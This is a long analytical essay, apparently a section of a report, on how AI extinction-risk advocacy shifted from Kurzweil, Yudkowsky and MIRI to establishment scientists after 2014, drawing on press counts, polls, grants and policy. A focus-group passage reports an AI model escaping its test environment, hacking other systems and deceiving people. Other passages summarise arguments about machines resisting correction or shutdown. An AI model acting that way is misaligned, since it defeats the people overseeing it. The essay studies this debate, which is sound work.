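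The first changes also don't match the timing of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. Its breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, but the op-ed's main examples were self-driving cars, a quiz-show computer and digital assistants. DeepMind did not announce its program's first win against a Go champion until January 2016, after Hawking had written his answers on Reddit. Deep learning's later successes fit the changes that Ngo described much better. By 2019 people could see AI improve as companies bought more hardware, so they could explain how a superintelligence might arise without assuming that a machine would rewrite itself.

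Lack of space explains the omission of a mechanism better in the extinction statement than in the op-ed. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, which leaves no room for a mechanism, and its vagueness probably also helped people who disagreed about the mechanism to sign it. The op-ed was long enough to mention Johnny Depp and a message from aliens, so it could also have described a machine with the wrong goal. Hawking explained that idea in 2015 in two sentences about ants.

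The change between the op-ed and the January 2015 letter probably had more to do with the audience, since Tegmark and Russell worked on both. The letter reuses the op-ed's sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence, but it leaves war out of the op-ed's hope of ending "war, disease, and poverty". The op-ed needed to attract newspaper readers, while the letter needed signatures from AI researchers, many of whom doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thanked several senior researchers and MIRI's director for their comments on the research document. They also complained that people had called their concerns "anti-AI". None of the three has said that they played down the intelligence explosion to win support, but Tegmark included it again in his own book.

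The scientists also did not invent the argument about goals, which Wiener had put in writing in 1960 and Yudkowsky in 2006. Russell and Hawking could bring it to people who had never read Wiener or Yudkowsky. Hawking's own source is less certain. By October 2015 he could have met the argument in Bostrom's book, in Russell's essay or in the document attached to the letter he had signed, but the only person he credited was Steve Omohundro, who had presented his work on self-improving machines at the Singularity Summit in 2007.

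## Whether the earlier spokespeople were displaced

Displacement would mean that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and their organisations lost press attention, institutional standing or influence over the argument to the scientists who spoke out from 2014. They could lose one of these without losing the others. Kurzweil seems to have faded from British coverage of existential risk years before the op-ed. MIRI gained eminent advisers, but a newer institute took over its role of bringing people together. The scientists continued to use ideas that Yudkowsky and others had developed online.

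### Names in the newspapers

On 8 June 2023 Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, far too many to read for a blog post, so she narrowed the search to British newspapers. That left about 200 articles, the earliest from 2007. The main figures appear in her account as follows:

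| Person | When | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2007 only | Guest on a BBC television series about the future |
| Bostrom | 2007 onwards | The same series, then his institute and his book |
| Rees | 2012 onwards | The launch of CSER, then his own books |
| Hawking | 2014 onwards | The op-ed, then further warnings |
| Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | 2014 | The op-ed |
| Musk | More often from 2015 | Warnings about AI, then his companies OpenAI and Neuralink |
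| Hinton | 2023 | His departure from Google |

Kurzweil's name disappeared from this set of articles seven years before the op-ed and five years before Rees helped to launch CSER, so neither event can have displaced him. He had also had little prominence in them. The one 2007 article that Nerlich describes was about a series presented by the physicist Michio Kaku, with Kurzweil as one of several guests.

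Nerlich's search terms, which favoured Rees, may also explain much of Kurzweil's absence, since he was known for the word "singularity". An article about his plans to live for ever would have turned up only if it also used the phrase "existential risk". Nerlich gave no count for each name, so her account shows whom she noticed as she read rather than how often newspapers quoted each person. She said that her post only scratched the surface.

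Yudkowsky does not appear in her account, although the search terms suited him better than they suited Kurzweil, because he had been writing about global catastrophe for years. British newspapers had probably never paid him much attention, so the scientists could not have taken that attention from him.

Oxford researchers made a more systematic count in 2018, but they counted something different. They analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six British outlets, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. *Making Robots Public* (2019), from Wolfson College, Cambridge, lists the outlets as the *Telegraph*, Mail Online, the *Guardian*, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of *Wired*. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* reported that the sample contained 760 articles.

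Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles, or about 90. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. But the sample included all coverage of AI, even stories about running shoes and coffee delivery, and many of the mentions of Musk may have been about his cars. The figures therefore don't show who was warning about AI, only that by 2018 scientists of any kind generally got less space in AI coverage than company executives did.

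### Musk as a rival voice

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was not an establishment scientist. In October 2014, answering an audience question at an MIT symposium, he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* recalled that Hawking's essay had "made waves" that spring, and predicted that Musk's remark would cause twice as much controversy among computer enthusiasts.

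People at MIRI thought the difference was much bigger than that. Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications there, argued in the Less Wrong post *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* that people who worried about AI should be far blunter in public. He quoted Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which contrasted the effects of Hawking's article and Musk's comments. In the discussion, Bensinger said he had watched events from inside MIRI in 2014 and thought the article had "a negligible impact and the Musk stuff had a huge impact".

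Another contributor pointed out that the comparison left out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk was reacting to when he tweeted about AI that summer. Musk's bluntness might have achieved little if Oxford University Press had not first published a sober book on the subject. Bensinger agreed that the book was extremely important, but said that underneath its academic tone it was about as strange as a book could be.

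Bensinger was recalling events from eight years earlier, and Musk was a convenient example for someone arguing for bluntness. "Negligible" also fits badly with The Daily Dot's report from the time and the wave of coverage Tegmark remembered. The op-ed, the book, Musk's remarks and Hawking's BBC interview all came within about eight months, and reporters covering one often mentioned another, so it would be very hard to separate their effects now.

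By 2017 the two kinds of celebrity had merged. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, wrote that audiences always asked him whether AI would wipe people out, and that their worry came partly from "some of the smartest people alive". His examples were Hawking, Musk, Tegmark, the writer Sam Harris and Bill Gates. He left out Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, but also Russell, who knew far more about AI than any of the five. If fame displaced anyone from such lists, it displaced experts as well as futurists.

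A review of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in New Left Review offers a reason why physicists did so well. The reviewer wrote that science popularisers are "nearly always physicists and usually cosmologists" because they can so easily present grand visions of the universe. He placed Tegmark in a line from Carl Sagan to Hawking and Rees, and thought that people concerned with AI safety mostly followed this pattern, "with an admixture of wealthy industrialists". On this account, Hawking did not take Kurzweil's place in the press, because newspapers already had a place for famous cosmologists and Hawking had filled it for decades before he spoke about AI.

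Kurzweil's website showed no sign of rivalry. The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (5 May 2014) summarised the op-ed and credited it to all four authors. It carried a picture of a Reaper military drone, and its only example of the risks was weapons that choose their own targets. The summary left out the op-ed's mention of the singularity.

### MIRI and its new allies

Readers of Less Wrong were pleased with the op-ed and a little condescending about it. One called it the biggest endorsement the cause had received, though it said nothing new. Another, who had met Russell as a student and thought well of him, was startled to see his name, and gave little weight to the physicists because they were so far outside their field. Some wished that Peter Norvig had signed too, or that the article had appeared somewhere more dignified than the Huffington Post. One reader thought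 it contained too little argument to persuade anyone who wasn't already worried.

A few readers took the message from the aliens literally. They discussed whether people could build a friendly AI before the aliens arrived, and whether it might copy everyone's mind into storage and send probes to distant galaxies. The newspaper op-ed had left out this sort of speculation, but it was still common on Less Wrong.

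The same readers disagreed about MIRI's position. One was surprised that Russell had not mentioned the institute in an interview, given that his textbook cites Yudkowsky. Another was not surprised, because MIRI had no mainstream academic status and was not about to get any. The first replied that MIRI made up for this by having been the only organisation doing reasonably productive work on AI safety.

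Russell's conduct that year gives some support to both. In a February 2014 conversation with GiveWell, he recommended consulting Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the computer scientists Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan, and Bostrom, none of whom worked at MIRI. Two months later he put his name to an op-ed that listed MIRI among the four institutes doing serious research. A MIRI brochure from about 2015 listed Russell and Bostrom as research advisers and Tegmark as a general adviser, and MIRI's team page still listed Russell in late 2024.

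MIRI gained standing from scientists such as Russell and Tegmark. The brochure mentions Russell's 150 publications and nine by Tegmark with more than 500 citations each. It introduces Yudkowsky as a decision theorist whose views have "had a major impact on ongoing debates in the field". Tegmark's entry credits the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with helping to bring industry and university leaders together to discuss AI safety.

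MIRI had once played a similar role with the Singularity Summit. Tegmark's group, FLI, did not displace MIRI from that role, because MIRI sold the Summit more than a year before FLI existed. FLI took on the role later, with a better guest list.

Both establishment scientists and the earlier spokespeople signed the open letter of January 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* announced the signatories in groups. It began with AI scientists such as Russell and Tom Dietterich, the president of the field's main American association, and then said that the "AI safety researchers" Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had "also signed on". The list also included Hawking, and it gave Yudkowsky a professional title that hardly anyone had used when he started his work.

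Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters that "top AI scientists" had signed the letter and that it cited several of MIRI's papers. He also reported that Musk had given $10 million for research of this kind, which FLI would distribute, and included a link for applicants. He did not complain that FLI, then less than a year old, would choose which projects to fund in a subject MIRI had worked on for over a decade.

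In June 2015, Muehlhauser announced on MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* page that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Russell had advised the year before. The board unanimously supported his replacement, Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who had joined MIRI's research team in April 2014. Muehlhauser's new job suggests that work at MIRI had become a respectable qualification, at least among funders of unusual causes.

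The scientists' prestige had less influence within AI research. *Diary of a Doomer*, a 2026 memoir by an AI safety researcher, describes its author's excitement when Russell began to speak out, since Russell was "a gold-star academic if ever there was one". But colleagues who worked on neural networks dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that their own methods were replacing. By 2016, strangers at conferences would listen politely as the author described his work on preventing human extinction, then change the subject as if he belonged to a cult.

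The old associations also lasted. In the discussion of Bensinger's post, a former researcher at a big technology company's AI laboratory said that when anyone brought up the dangers of advanced AI over lunch, colleagues found it distracting and rude, and wondered, "are you one of those LessWrong people?" This was eight years after the op-ed. It is only one person's experience, but if it was at all typical, Hawking and Russell had not replaced the earlier spokespeople in the minds of many researchers.

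### Whose ideas the scientists used

Some of the best evidence of Yudkowsky's influence comes from a critic. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay written after he had begun to say that catastrophe was almost certain, warns readers not to rely on his judgement. It nevertheless calls him, along with Bostrom, "the person most responsible for developing and popularizing these concerns".

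Mainstream researchers had also used Yudkowsky's term "friendly AI". In Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander quotes David McAllester, one of the researchers on Alexander's list, as writing that it was prudent "to consider the issue of friendly AI". Steve Omohundro named Yudkowsky when he used the term. Kurzweil also had academic readers. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, said he had taken the singularity seriously since 2006, partly because of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he found "sensational but on the whole extremely compelling".

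Russell drew on the bloggers as well. In *Human Compatible* he went through his colleagues' reasons for not worrying about AI, and ended the chapter with a passage from Alexander's blog. Alexander had written that the "skeptics" and the "believers" both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without panicking or banning AI research. He quoted the passage in his *Book Review* and joked that he couldn't have put it better himself.

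Yudkowsky's arguments reached new readers under other people's names, and this is probably the kind of displacement that hurt him most. GiveWell's notes on its conversation with Russell credit Bostrom with the "paperclip argument", about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, while Alexander calls it "Yudkowsky and Bostrom's". An Oxford philosopher is easier to cite than a blogger without a university post.

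Neither Yudkowsky nor Russell had displaced science fiction's idea of the conscious robot, even among scholars. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two scholarly databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. In a considerable share of them, the loss of control depends on a machine becoming conscious, sentient or capable of moral feeling. One author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Yudkowsky in 2008 and Russell in 2014 had both explained that the danger does not require any of this.

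### Respectability

Alexander attributes the change since 2007 to a "respectability cascade", a term from his 2019 post that he recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*. Someone with little to lose defends a taboo view, which makes it slightly safer for a more respectable person to agree. That person's support then makes it safer for someone more respectable still. His example is being openly gay. In the case of AI, people on the internet came first, then Gates, Hawking and Musk, and finally leading AI researchers.

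Alexander thought Russell's *Human Compatible* mattered, apart from its contents, as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's book had served this purpose earlier, but Bostrom was a philosopher. Alexander called Russell's "a bizarrely normal, respectable book" and could imagine his mother nodding along to it.

The dates only partly fit a cascade. Russell's 1995 textbook and Hawking's 2001 warning came before any wave of respectable opinion could have encouraged them. Several researchers on Alexander's list had also spoken before the celebrities. Davison's interest dates from 2006, and McAllester led the group on long-term control at the AI association's panel of 2008–09. So not all of these scientists needed the earlier spokespeople to make the subject safe. A cascade better explains why listeners became willing to take the warning seriously,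 and why dozens of researchers signed a letter together in 2015 when few had spoken out alone.

Bensinger drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought that many AI researchers were already privately worried but kept quiet because the subject sounded weird, and that each saw only the others' silence. In his view, careful, respectable wording would prolong this by making plain speech seem risky. "If you want to normalize weird stuff fast, you have to be weird," he wrote. The two views are partly compatible, because a cascade cannot start until someone accepts ridicule. But Alexander's account implies that the eccentrics become less useful as more eminent people join, while Bensinger wanted everyone to become blunter.

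### Old aims under a new name

Some critics think nobody was displaced, because the scientists made the movement look respectable while its aims stayed the same. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the best-known version of this argument. According to a summary by Bareis and colleagues, they trace the talk of existential risk to a "TESCREAL bundle" of ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism and cosmism are older relatives of transhumanism. Rationalism here means the community around Less Wrong, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

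In his review, Alexander confirmed some of this ancestry from his own experience. He wrote that he had become interested in AI safety "by hanging out with transhumanists and neophiles", whereas Russell had come to it through sober researchers. He supposed that Russell's version sounded more normal because Russell had "fewer crazy people" among his intellectual influences.

Grba makes a more precise argument, based on Bostrom's definition of existential risk in a 2002 essay. On Grba's reading, Bostrom treated anything that stops humanity from reaching technological maturity or spreading beyond Earth as an existential failure, whatever the cause. A fair and stable world that gave up major technological progress would then belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Someone who accepts the definition has therefore accepted a good deal of transhumanism, perhaps without noticing.

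This objection to the definition is fair, and it applies to some of the scientists. Tegmark devoted a chapter of *Life 3.0* to settling the universe with the help of superintelligence, including power stations that run on black holes and shells around stars to collect their energy. Rees expects electronic successors to humanity, and Hawking once wanted to connect brains to computers. None of them hid these hopes, but the op-ed did not mention them.

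The objection weakens the warning itself much less, because showing where an argument came from doesn't show that any of its steps is false. Human extinction would be a disaster on almost any view of the future, including the view that people should stay as they are. Rees used "existential risk" for any catastrophic setback to civilisation, which has nothing to do with leaving Earth. Russell's argument about the off switch works just as well for someone who dislikes transhumanism.

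Critics who group so many people together also include some unlikely members. Bareis and colleagues say that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, though they also call him a "tech accelerationist", someone who wants technology to advance faster. Grba complains that Russell does not acknowledge flawed and harmful AI systems already in use. But *Human Compatible* has a chapter on surveillance, drones, biased algorithms and faked videos, and Alexander's main criticism of the book was that Russell made these present-day harms sound worse than the evidence showed.

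Bareis and colleagues' claim that acclaimed scientists have brought the idea of existential risk "considerable legitimacy and media attention" is better supported. Alexander and Bensinger would agree with it, though they disagree with the critics about whether the idea deserved that legitimacy and attention.

### Who speaks now

Yudkowsky returned to a general audience in 2023, when *Time* magazine published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough", his response to FLI's call for a six-month pause. One reader on Less Wrong doubted that the article would reach a wider public, but another said that a very non-technical friend had just sent it to them unprompted. A third put the risk of ruin at about 1 per cent and thought that the estimates of Yudkowsky and those who agreed with him were far too high.

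In 2025, twelve years after MIRI cut back its public outreach, its two best-known figures, Yudkowsky and Soares, published a book for the mass market, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist who had read a draft, wrote in a post named after the book that Yudkowsky had been giving this warning "for decades". He also passed on Yudkowsky and Soares's request that buyers order early to help the book onto the bestseller lists.

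The earlier spokespeople could now use other people's prestige. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares advised readers to answer dismissive listeners by mentioning the Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and most-cited researchers who saw a real problem, and asking what the listener knew that these experts didn't. "You don't need to talk like it's a fringe concern, because it isn't," he wrote. Nobody at the Singularity Institute could have made this appeal to authority in 2007, though it has the usual weakness that other eminent researchers disagree.

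AI companies' own leaders and staff have become some of the most prominent voices on AI risk. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing safety laws for the leading laboratories. These insiders know the latest systems far better than Hawking or Yudkowsky could, but they also earn their living by building them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the people most worried about AI have paid too little attention to ordinary citizens, who already fear for their jobs and their privacy.

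On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Anthropic's leaders signed in 2023, published another calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's report *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories included Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Tegmark had organised the 2014 op-ed, which gave much the same warning as Anthropic now does.

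## Effects on public opinion, funding and policy

The scientists' endorsements had their clearest effect on research funding. Any effect on public opinion is hard to detect. When officials in Washington, Brussels and London wrote about AI between 2016 and 2018, they gave priority to more ordinary risks. Musk and Bostrom were also giving warnings in 2014, and AI kept improving, so a change that followed the op-ed may have had other causes.

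### Polls before and after ChatGPT

The Monmouth University Poll telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, four months after Hawking's BBC interview, and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, a total of 44 per cent. A British poll that year, cited in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), found that about one person in three saw the rise of AI as a threat to humanity.

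Monmouth had not asked its question before 2014, so its 44 per cent can't show whether Hawking had worried anyone. It did repeat a more general question from 1987, and the Monmouth University Poll (2023) put both questions to 805 adults in January 2023:

| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Equal harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
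| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | Not asked | 44% | 55% |

The share expecting mostly harm hardly changed in 36 years. In 2015, people who had heard a lot about recent AI were no more worried about human survival than people who had heard nothing (44 and 47 per cent). If the scientists' warnings had frightened many people, those who followed the news should have been more worried. But education may have hidden an effect of the news, because graduates had heard more about AI and were much less worried than people who had not gone beyond high school.

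In Monmouth's polls, worry about human survival rose by 11 percentage points between 2015 and 2023, more than sampling error would easily explain. Monmouth did not ask about it in between, and by the January 2023 poll, ChatGPT had been out for two months and 60 per cent of respondents had heard of products like it.

A cruder series of surveys suggests that much of the change came late. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has asked samples of 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 7 per cent named AI, robots or computers in the first survey, more than eight years after the op-ed. The share rose to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in the most recent survey, all years after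 Hawking's death. Otto calls the method rough, partly because some people clearly did not take the questions seriously.

An American survey of 2,000 people, with results in GovAI's *Appendix C*, also suggests that the early warnings had not made AI a leading public fear. Respondents rated harm from AI in the next ten years as joint least likely of 15 global risks. But someone who accepted Hawking's long-term warning could have given the same rating.

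Polls with different wording are a poor guide to trends. In spring 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reported a Reuters poll of 4,415 adults in which 61 per cent agreed that AI poses risks to humanity. Someone can agree with that because they worry about unemployment or faked videos rather than extinction.

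### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was and mark particular hopes and fears. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of people losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

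The tripling started from a very low level, as the readers marked this fear in only 231 paragraphs over thirty years. Because some fears were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if one of its three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about one in five marked paragraphs did not belong. They also found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, but they used software trained on the newspaper labels, so any bias in those labels could have carried over.

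Coverage of AI rose sharply in late 2009, more than four years before the op-ed. Fast and Horvitz noted that this followed advances in deep learning and a front-page story about the 2008–09 panel of AI researchers, which Horvitz had helped to lead. They illustrated the fear of losing control of AI with an article from 2009. A 2015 article names Hawking and Musk as worried about AI, so the scientists did become part of the coverage. But with only a few hundred paragraphs, Hawking's effect can't be separated from the effects of Musk's remarks and Bostrom's book. Optimistic articles also outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

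### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The best test would give several groups the same warning about extinction and attribute it to Hawking, a company executive, an actor or nobody. No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest one with clear results concerned AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a positive message, a negative message or none. The message came either from a scientist or from a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with people who read nothing, their ratings changed by:

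| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses too much energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved ratings by about 50 points, while the messenger moved them by at most two. The messenger had a significant effect on only one of many outcomes, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge, which could easily be chance. The negative messages were only about energy, but they also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by about 10 points.

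This is weak evidence about Hawking. The scientist was not famous, and the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority. People may also need a trusted source more for a claim about extinction than for one about electricity, because they can more easily imagine checking a claim about electricity.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, used a design closer to this question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Zhang has published the raw answers. But this study also treated scientists as a category, and included no one as famous as Hawking.

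*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested how 111 AI experts responded to different texts. Some read an excerpt by Stuart Russell, while others read Bill Joy's 2000 essay, or a vivid scenario about the near future, or an ordinary *Wired* article. Each author made a different argument, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of Russell's reputation.

Campaigners have tried company executives as messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which people recorded their reactions as they listened. In July they heard that they should worry because Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI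 model escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Both groups found this much more persuasive. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the versions at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the polls, in which worry grew after people saw what AI could do.

Hawking's distance from AI, which his critics held against him, may have made him more believable to the public than Russell. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* describes an American survey in which AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against about 3.6 for scientists in general. But people may have felt differently in 2014, a decade before the survey, when AI was not yet a controversial industry.

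The choice of risk also seems to matter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Harm to jobs and children did best. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about AI harms raised concern more when they followed a single victim than when they gave statistics. The 2014 warnings were about extinction and had no victims to describe.

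### Did talk of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' complaint about distraction in three experiments with about 10,800 people. The participants were from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. They read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

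In survey experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe increased worry about it but did not reduce worry about AI's present harms, which was much greater to begin with. So headlines like those of 2014 can raise concern for at least a few minutes, but the experiments don't show how long it lasts.

Findings about individuals can't settle the dispute about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. Some critics add that talk of extinction drew investment into AI by making the technology seem powerful. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and much of the worry.

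Max Tegmark also complained about distraction, but he blamed films. *Terminator Genisys* opened the same week that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its first research grants. In FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", not that it would happen.

### Where Musk's money went

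Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million on 15 January 2015, four days after CSER publicised the open letter on AI safety. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." If Musk meant this, he was influenced by the signatures of AI researchers such as Russell, not by Hawking's.

But Musk had been warning about AI since the summer before the letter, so the letter was not what persuaded him. CSER (2015) also reported that he was one of its advisers and had attended the FLI conference behind the letter. He might well have paid for work on AI risk without any physicists' involvement, but he would have been less likely to pay for a competition among university researchers, because nobody had organised one before FLI did.

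Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 AI safety grants, and 37 won. Musk had limited his share of this round to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than the available money could fund. FLI planned to award about $7 million, although its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million.

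The largest grant went to Bostrom, for a centre on AI policy that Oxford would run with Cambridge. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said that it would make his institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives the amount for research on weapons, and Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced one of the smallest grants:

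| Recipient | Grant | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | The policy centre |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines |
| Heather Roff | $136,000 | Keeping AI weapons under human control |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 | Reasoning skills for AI researchers |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | $88,050 | A summer programme in applied rationality |
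| Moshe Vardi, Rice | $69,000 | A meeting on AI and jobs |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | Forecasting AI |

Most of the 37 projects were technical. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed simple models of machines that have no incentive to resist correction. Owain Evans wanted to infer what people value from choices that are often irrational, such as putting off work. Tom Dietterich studied how a machine could act cautiously when it meets something its designers never thought of. Some of the money that followed the warnings also paid for Vardi's meeting in Washington, which he hoped would replace the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the media.

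Eighteen months later, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant holders had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might describe what they were already doing as safety research. Because it had helped pay for the programme and FLI staff read the review before publication, the doubts in the review are stronger evidence than the praise.

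Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, was one of the reviewers. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four won grants.

Russell attracted much more money than FLI could give him. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch his centre at Berkeley (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016), nearly as much as Musk's share of the 2015 round. Russell had about $340,000 from FLI at the time, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not open a centre without substantial new funding, so its grant was probably decisive. The op-ed was probably not decisive, because GiveWell was already consulting Russell before it appeared and valued his knowledge of AI.

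### Washington, Brussels and London

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described an intelligence explosion in which people might lose control or even go extinct. It mentioned recent statements by "some influential industry leaders", a phrase that fits Musk and Bill Gates better than Hawking or Russell, though the passage names none of them. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

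They reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and pay for long-term research. This partly granted the op-ed's modest request for more research. But the overlap does not extend to stronger measures, such as the restrictions on the most powerful systems that Russell later wanted. A government would have no reason to impose those unless it took the risk of extinction seriously.

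The White House had other reasons to study AI in 2016. That March, a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and companies were investing heavily in the field.

The European Parliament came close to endorsing the scientists' fear in a resolution on robots and the law. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote a draft in May 2016 warning that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten humanity's ability to ensure "the survival of the species". The Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, but the final text dropped the reference to survival and kept only the possibility that AI might surpass human intelligence in the long term.

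Most of the resolution concerned liability for accidents, jobs and privacy. Members also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" in law, so that they could be held responsible for damage. They called it essential that humans always keep control of intelligent machines. This is close to Russell's concern, but they did not explain why control might fail. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and later cites Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It does not credit any scientist for its sentence about surpassing human intelligence.

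In Britain, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018, nine months after Martin Rees had chaired the discussion of long-term AI risk at Westminster. Rees, a member of the Lords, was not on the committee. Its members considered superintelligent machines but decided that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They wrote about biased data, jobs, legal liability and the power of large technology companies. They also proposed that AI should never be given the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. This principle would apply to an autonomous armed drone as well as a superintelligence, so it doesn't show that Hawking had persuaded them.

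Galanos found Hawking's name in many policy proposals from 2016, but in these three cases officials either rejected long-term fears about AI as a basis for policy or gave them only a sentence. The officials could all have learned of those fears from Musk, Bostrom or films.

Russell's influence is easier to trace in a minor document from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Russell pressed the NSF, which funds much of America's university research, to include wording similar to FLI's own call for research. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the 2015 open letter.
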